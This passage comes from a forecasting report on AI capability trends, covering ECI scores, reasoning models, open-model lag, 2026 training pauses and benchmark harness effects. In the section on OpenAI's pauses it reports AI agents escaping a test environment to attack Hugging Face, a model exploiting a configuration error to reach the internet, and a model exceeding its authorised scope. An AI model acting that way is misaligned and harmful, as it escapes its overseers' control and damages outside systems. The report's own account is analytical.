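A level shift fits best, predicting Mythos 5's score to within a tenth of a point and Opus 5's to within one point. Both models scored too high for a one-off outlier and far too low for the steeper slope change. The milder slope change is harder to exclude because its prediction is inside the interval for Mythos 5 and just outside the one for Opus 5. If the intervals are too narrow, neither the milder slope change nor an outlier is completely ruled out. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic refits the index for each system card.

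Anthropic reached the same view in June. It said Mythos 5 was on the old trend line, "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump", and took this as evidence against compounding acceleration. In July, it saw no further change in slope but called the evidence inconclusive.

The later scores also make chance a poor explanation, unless Anthropic's choice of benchmarks favours all three models. Size can't be the whole explanation either. As thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 costs half as much as the Mythos-class model it matches. Anthropic matched Mythos Preview's AECI level with a cheaper model less than four months after announcing Mythos Preview.

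Opus 5 had almost the same AECI as Mythos 5, but Anthropic found it substantially worse at exploiting weaknesses. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 also substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber evaluations. The gap extended to a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins, in which Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in the other. A level shift on the index therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's cheaper models improved equally in every skill.

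The best correction to a forecast of Anthropic's own AECI is to raise the trend line by 5 to 6 points and keep its slope, which makes every predicted date about five months earlier. A forecast of the industry frontier needs a correction of at most two months, and possibly none, because Fable 5 was close to the existing trend line when it became generally available.

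## Reasoning models, a method that spread from one developer to all

Unlike Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's o1 clearly changed the industry's trend, because every leading developer was soon building reasoning models too. Once rivals had copied the method, the trend no longer depended on OpenAI staying ahead.

### What o1 added

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 17 December. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the long reasoning that these models write out before they answer. This training works best on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem several times, the program checks the attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely.

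OpenAI kept the details of its version secret. DeepSeek published a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which gives each attempt a weight:

weight = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts and gets a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training pushes the model towards each correct attempt with a weight of 1.73 and away from each wrong one with a weight of 0.58. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that are hard but not impossible for the current model, and a stronger model can learn from harder ones.

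The method gave developers two new ways to improve performance by using more compute. One is to let the model reason for longer when someone uses it. Epoch AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. A direct answer might take 500 tokens, so reasoning can use more than a hundred times as much compute on the same question.

The other is to do more reinforcement learning. If pretraining uses about 100 times as much compute as later training, as it once did, a tenfold increase in later training adds only 9% to the total, a hundredfold increase roughly doubles it, and a thousandfold increase makes it eleven times as large. A leading developer can easily make only the first two increases. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning took about 10% as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's o3, and between 10% and 100% as much for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. Developers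 may therefore have made most of the easy increases within a year of o1.

### How rivals copied it

The table lists the first reasoning models from four developers, with Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. The gain is the difference between each model's score and that of an earlier non-reasoning model from the same company.

| Reasoning model | Released | Days after o1-preview | ECI | Earlier model | Gain |
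|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 135.8 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 139.7 | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 21 January 2025 | 131 | 136.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 141.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 31 March 2025 | 200 | 144.6 | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 9.0 |

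DeepSeek provides the cleanest comparison, because it built R1 on the same base model as V3 and released it 25 days later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 18% more training compute than V3. Models that don't reason needed more than a year to gain 6.6 points. OpenAI's gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview was almost the same size, although GPT-4o may not be the model OpenAI started from. Similar gains at two companies suggest that the improvement came from the method rather than some other strength of OpenAI's.

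Adopting the method didn't guarantee a large gain. Google's first attempt improved on Gemini 2.0 Flash by only a point, but ten weeks later Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record from o1. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166, just behind joint leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June, also put the frontier at 166 for that date.

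### How far open models lag

Most open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from companies that don't set capability records, so their lag behind the best closed models is a continuing measure of how fast methods spread. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. It had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

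At 14 points a year, though, 8 points would take almost seven months. The lag in months depends on which closed model the forecaster compares against. R1 beat o1-mini, which had come out 130 days earlier, but not o1, which had come out only 34 days earlier. In the September data, developers of open models took 220 days to match o1 and 286 to match o3, compared with 497 for GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found similar timing on WeirdML, where open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but the first capable open reasoning model came out only four months after o1-preview.

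Other estimates mostly fall between three and seven months:

- On METR's time horizons, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a gap of 4.4 months, as calculated by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models.
- On hacking skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares the best open model with closed ones from six to seven months earlier.
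- On a visual test about assembling furniture, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months.
- In December 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concluded that public scores understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch AI's four-month gap would be seven or eight months.

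Having fewer chips also contributes to these lags, so the methods themselves probably spread faster than the scores. If a company introduces a method as easy to copy as o1's, forecasters should expect the strongest rivals to have it in about half a year.

### The acceleration that began before o1

Epoch AI analyzed the 2024 acceleration in two ways and got different start dates. When it sorted models by type, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6, with the faster trend starting at o1-mini in September. When it sorted them by date, the rate of improvement rose once, from about 8 points a year to 15, on 8 April. That was five months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1, so o1 can't have raised the scores at that point.

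Uncertainty about the date doesn't quite remove the problem, because the 90% interval ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before o1-preview came out.

The fitting method explains part of the gap. Because Epoch AI's two lines have to meet, the fit can only represent the jump that came with reasoning models by starting the steeper line earlier:

years too early = jump / (new speed − old speed)

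The formula gives 0.6 years for a jump of 4.7 points in September 2024 and unrounded speeds of 14.2 and 6.4 points a year, so the reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the other line in early February 2024. Models released between February and September were still near the lower line, which pulls the fitted bend later. A fitted date in April is therefore about what we would expect if the real change came in September.

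However, the scores of non-reasoning models also began rising faster in 2024. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and 13 months later the best non-reasoning model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 127.6. A straight line through the eight record-setting models from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5 rises by about 10.7 points a year. Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year averages this faster growth with the nearly flat year before it.

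The flat year was partly due to an earlier single-developer event. GPT-4 was so far ahead of its rivals in March 2023 that the record barely moved while they caught up. This makes the old trend look slower and the later acceleration larger. Against a baseline of 10.7 points a year, scores rose 1.3 times as fast with reasoning models, instead of 2.2 times. The 1.3 may be too low, because the baseline starts just as scores begin to climb and is therefore too steep. The initial jump is about 5 points with either baseline.

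By June 2026, the line for reasoning models had reached 162. The line rising at 6.4 points a year would have reached 144, and the one rising at 10.7 would have reached 151. On these figures, reasoning models raised the frontier by 11 to 18 points, or about 9 to 15 months of progress at the new speed, depending heavily on which line is used for comparison. Neither line shows what would have happened without reasoning models, because developers would have put the same money and staff into something else.

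METR's time horizons pose the same puzzle. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, fitted two joined lines to thousands of random subsets of the data, each omitting a fifth of the models. Half of the fitted breaks came before late April 2024, and 95% came before mid-May. Epoch AI's fit to METR's data puts the break in October 2024, shortly after o1-preview's release. The half-year gap between two analyses of the same measure suggests that the date is too unstable to identify a cause.

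The post also fitted separate lines to models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and its author took the result as good evidence that reasoning caused the change. But several things changed within a few months. Epoch AI lists heavier use of reinforcement learning, more compute when models are run, and models that write out their reasoning. A developer could increase reinforcement learning without making the other two changes, and perhaps one did before o1.

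### Would another developer have found it?

We can learn little about this from how quickly rivals copied the method, because they knew from September 2024 that it worked. Copying it also took little compute. DeepSeek used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1 beyond what it had spent on V3, so a company with a good base model could follow OpenAI within months without having worked on the idea beforehand.

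Evidence from before o1 is more useful. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. Commenters on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suspected that Anthropic had used reinforcement learning on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming for its time, but nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed this. In the METR results published by Epoch AI, the October 2024 version of that model has a time horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview, although the intervals overlap widely.

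However, DeepSeek had its training algorithm for seven months without releasing a reasoning model. It may have lacked a strong enough base model until V3 in December 2024, in which case R1 would have appeared at about the same time without OpenAI. Or it may have needed o1 as proof that long reasoning was worth the compute, and R1 would then have taken longer without OpenAI.

Since other companies already had much of what they needed, a delay of several years seems unlikely. The evidence can't distinguish a delay of three months from one of a year. In the earlier rough calculation, a three-month delay sets the frontier back by less than two months, and a one-year delay sets it back by about seven.

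### Releases that left the trend alone

By contrast, OpenAI built GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, by scaling up pretraining about tenfold. It scored 137.6, a record for models that don't reason and about four months ahead of the trend for such models. But o1 had scored 142.7 ten weeks earlier, so GPT-4.5 never set an overall record, and forecasters who followed only the frontier would have had no reason to revise their forecasts.

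Meta was slow to adopt the new method and fell behind. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1 405B was a point behind the record. Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models released in April 2025, answered without a long chain of reasoning and scored 133.0. That was 11.6 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, released six days earlier, and level with DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024. Between the two releases, Meta improved by 5.8 points a year, close to the earlier rate for models that don't reason. Meta lost about ten months relative to the frontier, but this didn't lower the industry's record.

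### How often technologies jump

Single inventions have changed trends in other technologies too. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, including ship sizes, bridge spans and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The group defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the past trend predicts, and measures its size in years of progress at the old rate.

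For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new invention now takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point is obviously outside it.

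| Kind of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years and robust | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 |

Sixty-three separate events caused the 88 jumps, but only ten of those events caused a large, robust jump. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive.

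These counts overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends that it thought were likely to contain them. It treats the figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The counts therefore don't show that a third of technologies experience a jump of a century or more.

The ten-year threshold also makes the count hard to apply to AI forecasts. The full o1 was 8.4 points above the old line for models that don't reason, or about 16 months ahead of trend, so it wouldn't count as a discontinuity. Neither of the AI trends in the investigation contains one. Chess ratings rose without a ten-year jump from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was also less than ten years ahead. The investigation gives no base rate for jumps of one or two years, the ones that matter for a forecast covering the next five.

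It is more useful as a guide to what follows a jump. The speed of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. This was a quick count that still needs checking. In superconductors, one new material in 1987 was 140 years ahead of trend, and the record temperature then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. A large jump is therefore some reason to expect faster progress afterwards, though there was no clear change in speed after Mythos Preview.

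AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the more specific argument that if intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, finding it might bring enormous progress in a single step. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things before, and large jumps were still rare. The history of o1 fits that reply, since the method was simple enough to copy within months but its first gains equaled little more than a year of progress.

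### When a method has a lasting effect

If one company keeps a method secret, the industry trend depends on how fast that company continues to improve. Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek could all use OpenAI's method, so it stayed in use after OpenAI lost its lead. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* argues that no company could have hidden a discovery important enough to change the trend permanently. That may be too strong, but the rapid copying of o1 suggests that such secrets don't last long.

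The method also has to keep giving returns as developers put more into it. A one-time gain raises the trend line without making it steeper. Reinforcement learning gave developers an input they could keep increasing, which can steepen the trend until that input takes up a large share of their compute. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* thinks the steeper growth has already ended. On METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that models complete four times out of five, the commenter sees rapid growth up to o3 and then a return to the earlier slope at a higher level.

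The ECI shows no such slowdown. The highest score rose at about 15 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, although by then xAI may have been using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Faster progress in pretraining, which OpenAI reported for 2026, may have made up for diminishing returns elsewhere.

A method that helps with only a few kinds of task may change an index without changing AI progress in general. The evidence for a faster trend comes mainly from mathematics and programming, although recent progress extends further. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. But the jump of 2024, and the steeper slope after it, may not fully apply to work that is hard to check automatically.

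## Pauses, withheld models and restrictions at one developer

Mythos Preview and o1 both put their makers above the earlier capability trend. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed some of their training and withheld finished models from the public. How much such a stop delays the whole industry depends mainly on how far behind the next company is.

### How much one company's stop can delay the record

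Suppose the leading developer is due to release a model that scores 170 on 1 March, and its closest rival will reach 170 on 13 June, 104 days later. If the leader stops for six weeks and then resumes at its old speed, it reaches 170 on 12 April, and the record comes 42 days late. If it stops for six months, the rival gets there first, and the record comes 104 days late. As long as rivals carry on as before,

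delay to the frontier ≤ the shorter of (length of the pause, time the runner-up needs to catch up)

The 104 days in the example is the median time rivals took to match OpenAI's record-setting models. In the nine cases listed earlier, rivals took between 47 and 352 days, so a six-week pause would have ended before any of them caught up. In seven of the nine cases, a rival would have caught up before a six-month pause ended.

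The formula gives the maximum delay. If the paused company wasn't going to set the next record, its pause doesn't delay the record. The company may also make up some of the lost time, for example by preparing better training data during the pause.

A pause also reduces how much research the field does. Suppose the paused company has 30% of the computing power at the leading developers. If its chips sit idle for six weeks, the field loses about 13 days of its total research input (0.30 × 42 days). If half of those chips run smaller experiments instead, the loss is about six days. This calculation assumes that developers share their findings, so it overstates the loss to rivals if the company would have kept its own secret.

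### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI paused some work on Astra, its next major model, because it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk.

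Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the August slowdown. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It had also stopped jobs in its research clusters where frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each job before restarting it. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Smaller training runs and the Astra work that already met the new security standards continued.

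ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) calls the postponed training run the biggest OpenAI had ever planned, but OpenAI itself refers only to reinforcement learning. The difference matters to forecasters because a delay to the largest pretraining run would hold back the base model that later work depends on.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Because the pause covered internal use, OpenAI's researchers also lost the help of their best models. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments.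 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting.

The two pauses together stopped OpenAI's main reinforcement learning for about 25 days. If rivals carried on, the pauses could have delayed the industry's record by at most that long, plus any further delay from the postponed run.

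Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Anthropic's delayed training

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to better protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no security incident prompted the decision.

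Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale internal research continued, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its safeguards were inadequate in January. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expected the smaller research projects to recover some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

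Outsiders can't verify the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have been busy with the later stages anyway. Anthropic's stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, provides some independent support because it had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

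Anthropic kept releasing models it had already trained. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The company then held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google did not slow down in the same way, with four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November by Freedom Bunker's count.

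Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a reasonable description of the effect on Anthropic, which could lose much of a two- or three-month lead. The industry as a whole is delayed by at most six weeks, and possibly not at all if Google or OpenAI was going to set the next record anyway.

METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week stop holds back as much progress as a twelve-week stop would have in 2025.

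### Why the ECI shows no effect yet

In October 2026, the ECI frontier was still on the trend that Epoch AI had fitted to records up to June. This is weak evidence that the pauses did no harm, because their effect would be too small to detect. At 14 points a year, OpenAI's 11-day pause would delay 0.4 points of progress, its two-week pause 0.5 points and Anthropic's six weeks 1.6 points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a record set in early September reached 3.3 points below the trend line, so a single record would fall outside it only if delayed by more than 3.3 points of progress, or almost three months.

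Anthropic's delay can't have affected the index yet, because the affected model won't begin pretraining until January 2027 at the earliest. Forecasters looking for the delay's effect should compare models released later in 2027 with a trend fitted to earlier ones.

### When a model exists before its release

The ECI and METR's published trend use release dates for most models. The capability date, the day a developer first has a model with a given ability, can be months earlier if the developer withholds the model.

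Anthropic's staff had wide use of Mythos Preview from late February 2026, and selected partners got access on 7 April. Fable 5 made a model of the same class available to everyone about three and a half months after staff gained wide use. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back.

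Withholding Mythos Preview delayed the public record less than it delayed Anthropic's own public releases, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in late April with a score close to the outside estimates for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had released an equally good model to everyone in late February, the record would have reached that level about two months earlier. With a release on 7 April, it would have done so about two weeks earlier. The two-month figure may be too high, because Anthropic's early version was weaker than the one its partners received.

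A constant gap between capability and release distorts a trend only slightly. If every developer waits three months, the whole line shifts three months later and keeps the same slope. It still gives correct dates for future releases, but its dates for when a company first has a given ability are three months too late.

If the gap grows, the measured slope is too low:

measured speed = true speed / (1 + yearly growth of the gap, in years)

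Suppose a developer improves its models by 14 points a year, and the delay before release grows from one month to four over one year. Two models finished 12 months apart then come out 15 months apart, so the rate measured from release dates is 14 / 1.25, or 11.2 points a year. A forecaster using that rate would expect models to reach a threshold 30 points away in 32 months instead of 26. If the delay then shrinks back to one month over the next year, the next release comes 9 months later and the measured rate rises to 18.7 points a year. The forecaster would see a slowdown followed by an acceleration, although the developer improved its models at a constant rate.

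Models that are never released bias the trend in the same direction. Developers are most likely to hold back their strongest models, because those have dangerous abilities, so the public frontier understates what exists. METR's higher estimate of the trend at Anthropic, which included unreleased models, is consistent with this. Release dates suit forecasts of what customers can buy, while capability dates suit forecasts of how much AI can help its own developers with research.

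Suspending a model after its release, as happened to Claude Fable 5, has no such effect, because Epoch AI already has its score and the record can't fall. An order to stop selling a model can still slow its developer later by reducing the revenue that pays for chips. If the order also bars the company from using the model internally, it can slow research immediately.

### What slower growth in compute would do

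A pause lasts for weeks, but a company can also slow down for years if it can't afford to keep increasing its compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model what this would do to METR's time horizon. They begin with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. F is an unknown function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, which describes research, E is the compute spent on experiments, λ sets how strongly research responds to that compute, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

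Dividing the second equation by A gives a growth rate for algorithms that is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run algorithms grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. If λ/β is one half, for example, research compute that grows fourfold a year doubles efficiency every year. Assuming that training and experiments each take a fixed share of the total, Whitfill and colleagues arrive at

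growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in training compute. Both the horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at steady rates between 2018 and 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

At Kwa and colleagues' rate of one doubling every 207 days, going from a 12-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes a little over two years. With half the growth in compute, it takes a little over four years. A six-week pause followed by a return to the old growth rate delays the milestone by six weeks.

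To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share algorithms, so if γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, or 95% after a correction for how well each model's size suited its training data. But the line flattened somewhat at the largest sizes, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

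The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending up to 2030. It has the company's compute growing at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slowing. As a result, it puts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same horizon arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. The delay is larger for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years.

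The key ratio, the growth of the horizon divided by the growth of compute, is based only on OpenAI. Whitfill and colleagues chose OpenAI because it had the most data on both. They estimated its compute from tax filings and Epoch AI figures, and had to guess which chips it used and how efficiently. If OpenAI turned compute into longer horizons unusually well, the ratio won't apply to Google or Anthropic. The projected slowdown also applies only to OpenAI. If OpenAI ran short of money while Google kept expanding, Google would soon set the records, and the delay to the industry would be closer to the time by which Google trails OpenAI than to four or seven years. The forecast fits the industry only if something holds back every developer, such as a shortage of chips or investment.

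The assumption of steady growth is also doubtful. In 2024 and 2025, horizons doubled about every four months instead of every seven. The model fits this only if compute growth sped up by a similar factor, or if new reasoning methods briefly lifted algorithms above their long-run path. Whitfill and colleagues leave out a third possibility, that AI does more of the research and speeds up algorithmic progress without more compute. In their main model, researchers have no effect on progress, so Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people to safety work would not slow it. The transfer would slow progress in the version in their appendix, which adds researchers to the equation.

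The model can still estimate the effect of extra compute use that continues after a pause. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's compute and horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so compute also doubled roughly every seven months. If the extra 20% applied to all of OpenAI's compute, it would delay the company's progress by about 54 days. If it applied to a third, the delay would be about 19 days. A permanent increase of this kind could therefore set OpenAI back about as far as its pauses did, although it would lower the trend only once, without changing its slope.

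### Estimating what a paused company missed

The ECI can't show how a paused company would have scored without the pause. Synthetic control is one way to estimate this. It builds a stand-in for the affected case from a weighted mix of unaffected ones. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to measure the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country. They found that a mix of about 85% Catalonia and 15% Madrid resembled the Basque Country before the violence. Basque output per person then fell about 10% below that of the mix.

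For AI companies, the estimate would be

missing progress = (w₁ × rival 1 + w₂ × rival 2 + …) − paused company's score

The weights w are positive, add up to 1 and make the mix match the paused company as closely as possible before the pause. If the paused company leads the others, the mix in this version can't match it, because an average of lower scores can't equal a higher one. The forecaster can correct for this by adding the company's usual lead to the mix.

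Suppose company A scored 150, 154 and 158 in three successive half-years. Rival B scored 146, 149 and 152, and rival C scored 142, 147 and 152. The average of B and C was 144, 148 and 152, which is 6 points below A each time. Company A then paused for half a year and stayed at 158. Without the pause it would have reached 162, so the true loss is 4 points. The table shows the estimated loss under three assumptions about its rivals.

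| Rivals' behaviour during the pause | B | C | Equal mix plus 6 | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They carry on as before | 155 | 157 | 162 | 4 |
| They speed up | 157 | 159 | 164 | 6 |
| They slow down | 153 | 155 | 160 | 2 |

The method gives the right answer only if the pause doesn't affect the rivals. They might speed up because they can hire the paused company's researchers or win its customers. But they might also slow down, either because they face less competition or because the same safety problem worries them. The scores alone can't show which of these happened.

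The method is a poor fit for the events of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their models had broken into outside systems during testing, and both then slowed some of their work, so neither is a clean comparison for the other. The remaining comparisons are Google and a few companies further behind. The usual check is to apply the method to each unpaused company as if it had paused, and see whether the estimated loss is as large. With only four rivals, the paused company would show the largest loss by chance one time in five, so even the clearest result would be weak evidence.

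### When several companies stop together

If several developers stop, the runner-up in the delay formula is the best developer still working. The table gives the longest possible delay to the record if the closest rival is 104 days behind the leader and Chinese developers are behind American ones by Epoch AI's average of seven months.

| Length of pause | Leader alone | All American developers | Every developer |
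|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 6 months | 3.4 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1 year | 3.4 months | 7 months | 1 year |

The maximum delay from a six-week pause is the same in every column, but the likely delay differs. A pause by one company delays the next record only if that company would have set it, whereas a pause by every developer delays it regardless of who was ahead. When every developer pauses, the field also loses six weeks of research input, compared with 13 days if only one company, with 30% of the compute, pauses.

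The slowdown of 2026 was somewhere between a lone pause and a joint one. In August, Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both held models back without a formal agreement requiring it. A pause by both would still have had little effect on the record as long as Google continued, because its best model was only just behind theirs in October.

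Anthropic and OpenAI both want common rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for laws that slow every leading developer. According to UA.News, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI argued on the same day that without common standards, a cautious company would lose to less careful competitors. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties.

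How a common rule affects a forecast depends on what the rule limits. A law that halved the growth of compute at every developer would change the slope of the trend, and Whitfill and colleagues' model would apply to the whole industry. Amodei prefers to let regulators block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching safeguards. Altman and Brockman propose a similar series of levels, where a company would have to show that it could handle the risks before entering each one. Under either proposal, progress would follow the old trend up to a limit and stop there until the developers met the standard. Forecasters could not use past scores to estimate how long that would take.

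Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version, with an exception for safety work. If each new model makes research 10% faster than the one before, a 14-day wait delays progress by about a day and a half per model and a 90-day wait by nine days, so at present the rule would hardly change a forecast.

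Pauses between models would matter far more if AI systems could build their successors without human help. Suppose the first successor takes 120 days to build, and each one after that takes half as long as the last. Ten generations would then take about 240 days. With a 90-day pause between generations, and little progress during the pauses, they would take 1,050 days, or almost three years. But if only one company paused, a rival with the same technology could still finish all ten in 240 days, and the industry's record would reflect the rival's pace.

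## When the measurement itself depends on one developer

The way a company's models are measured can also make the company appear to depart from the trend. Testers may give its model better software than they gave its rivals, or may be unsure how to score a model that cheats. Outsiders may not know how much compute the model took to train. In late 2026, some of the most influential evidence about the speed of AI progress came from measurements inside Anthropic and OpenAI that nobody else can repeat.

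### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a test run by ARC Prize, is a set of simple games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. A language model needs a harness to play, which is a program that shows it the game, carries out its moves and controls what it remembers between turns. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

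With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
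| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning effort on the Standard harness. Its best run on the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

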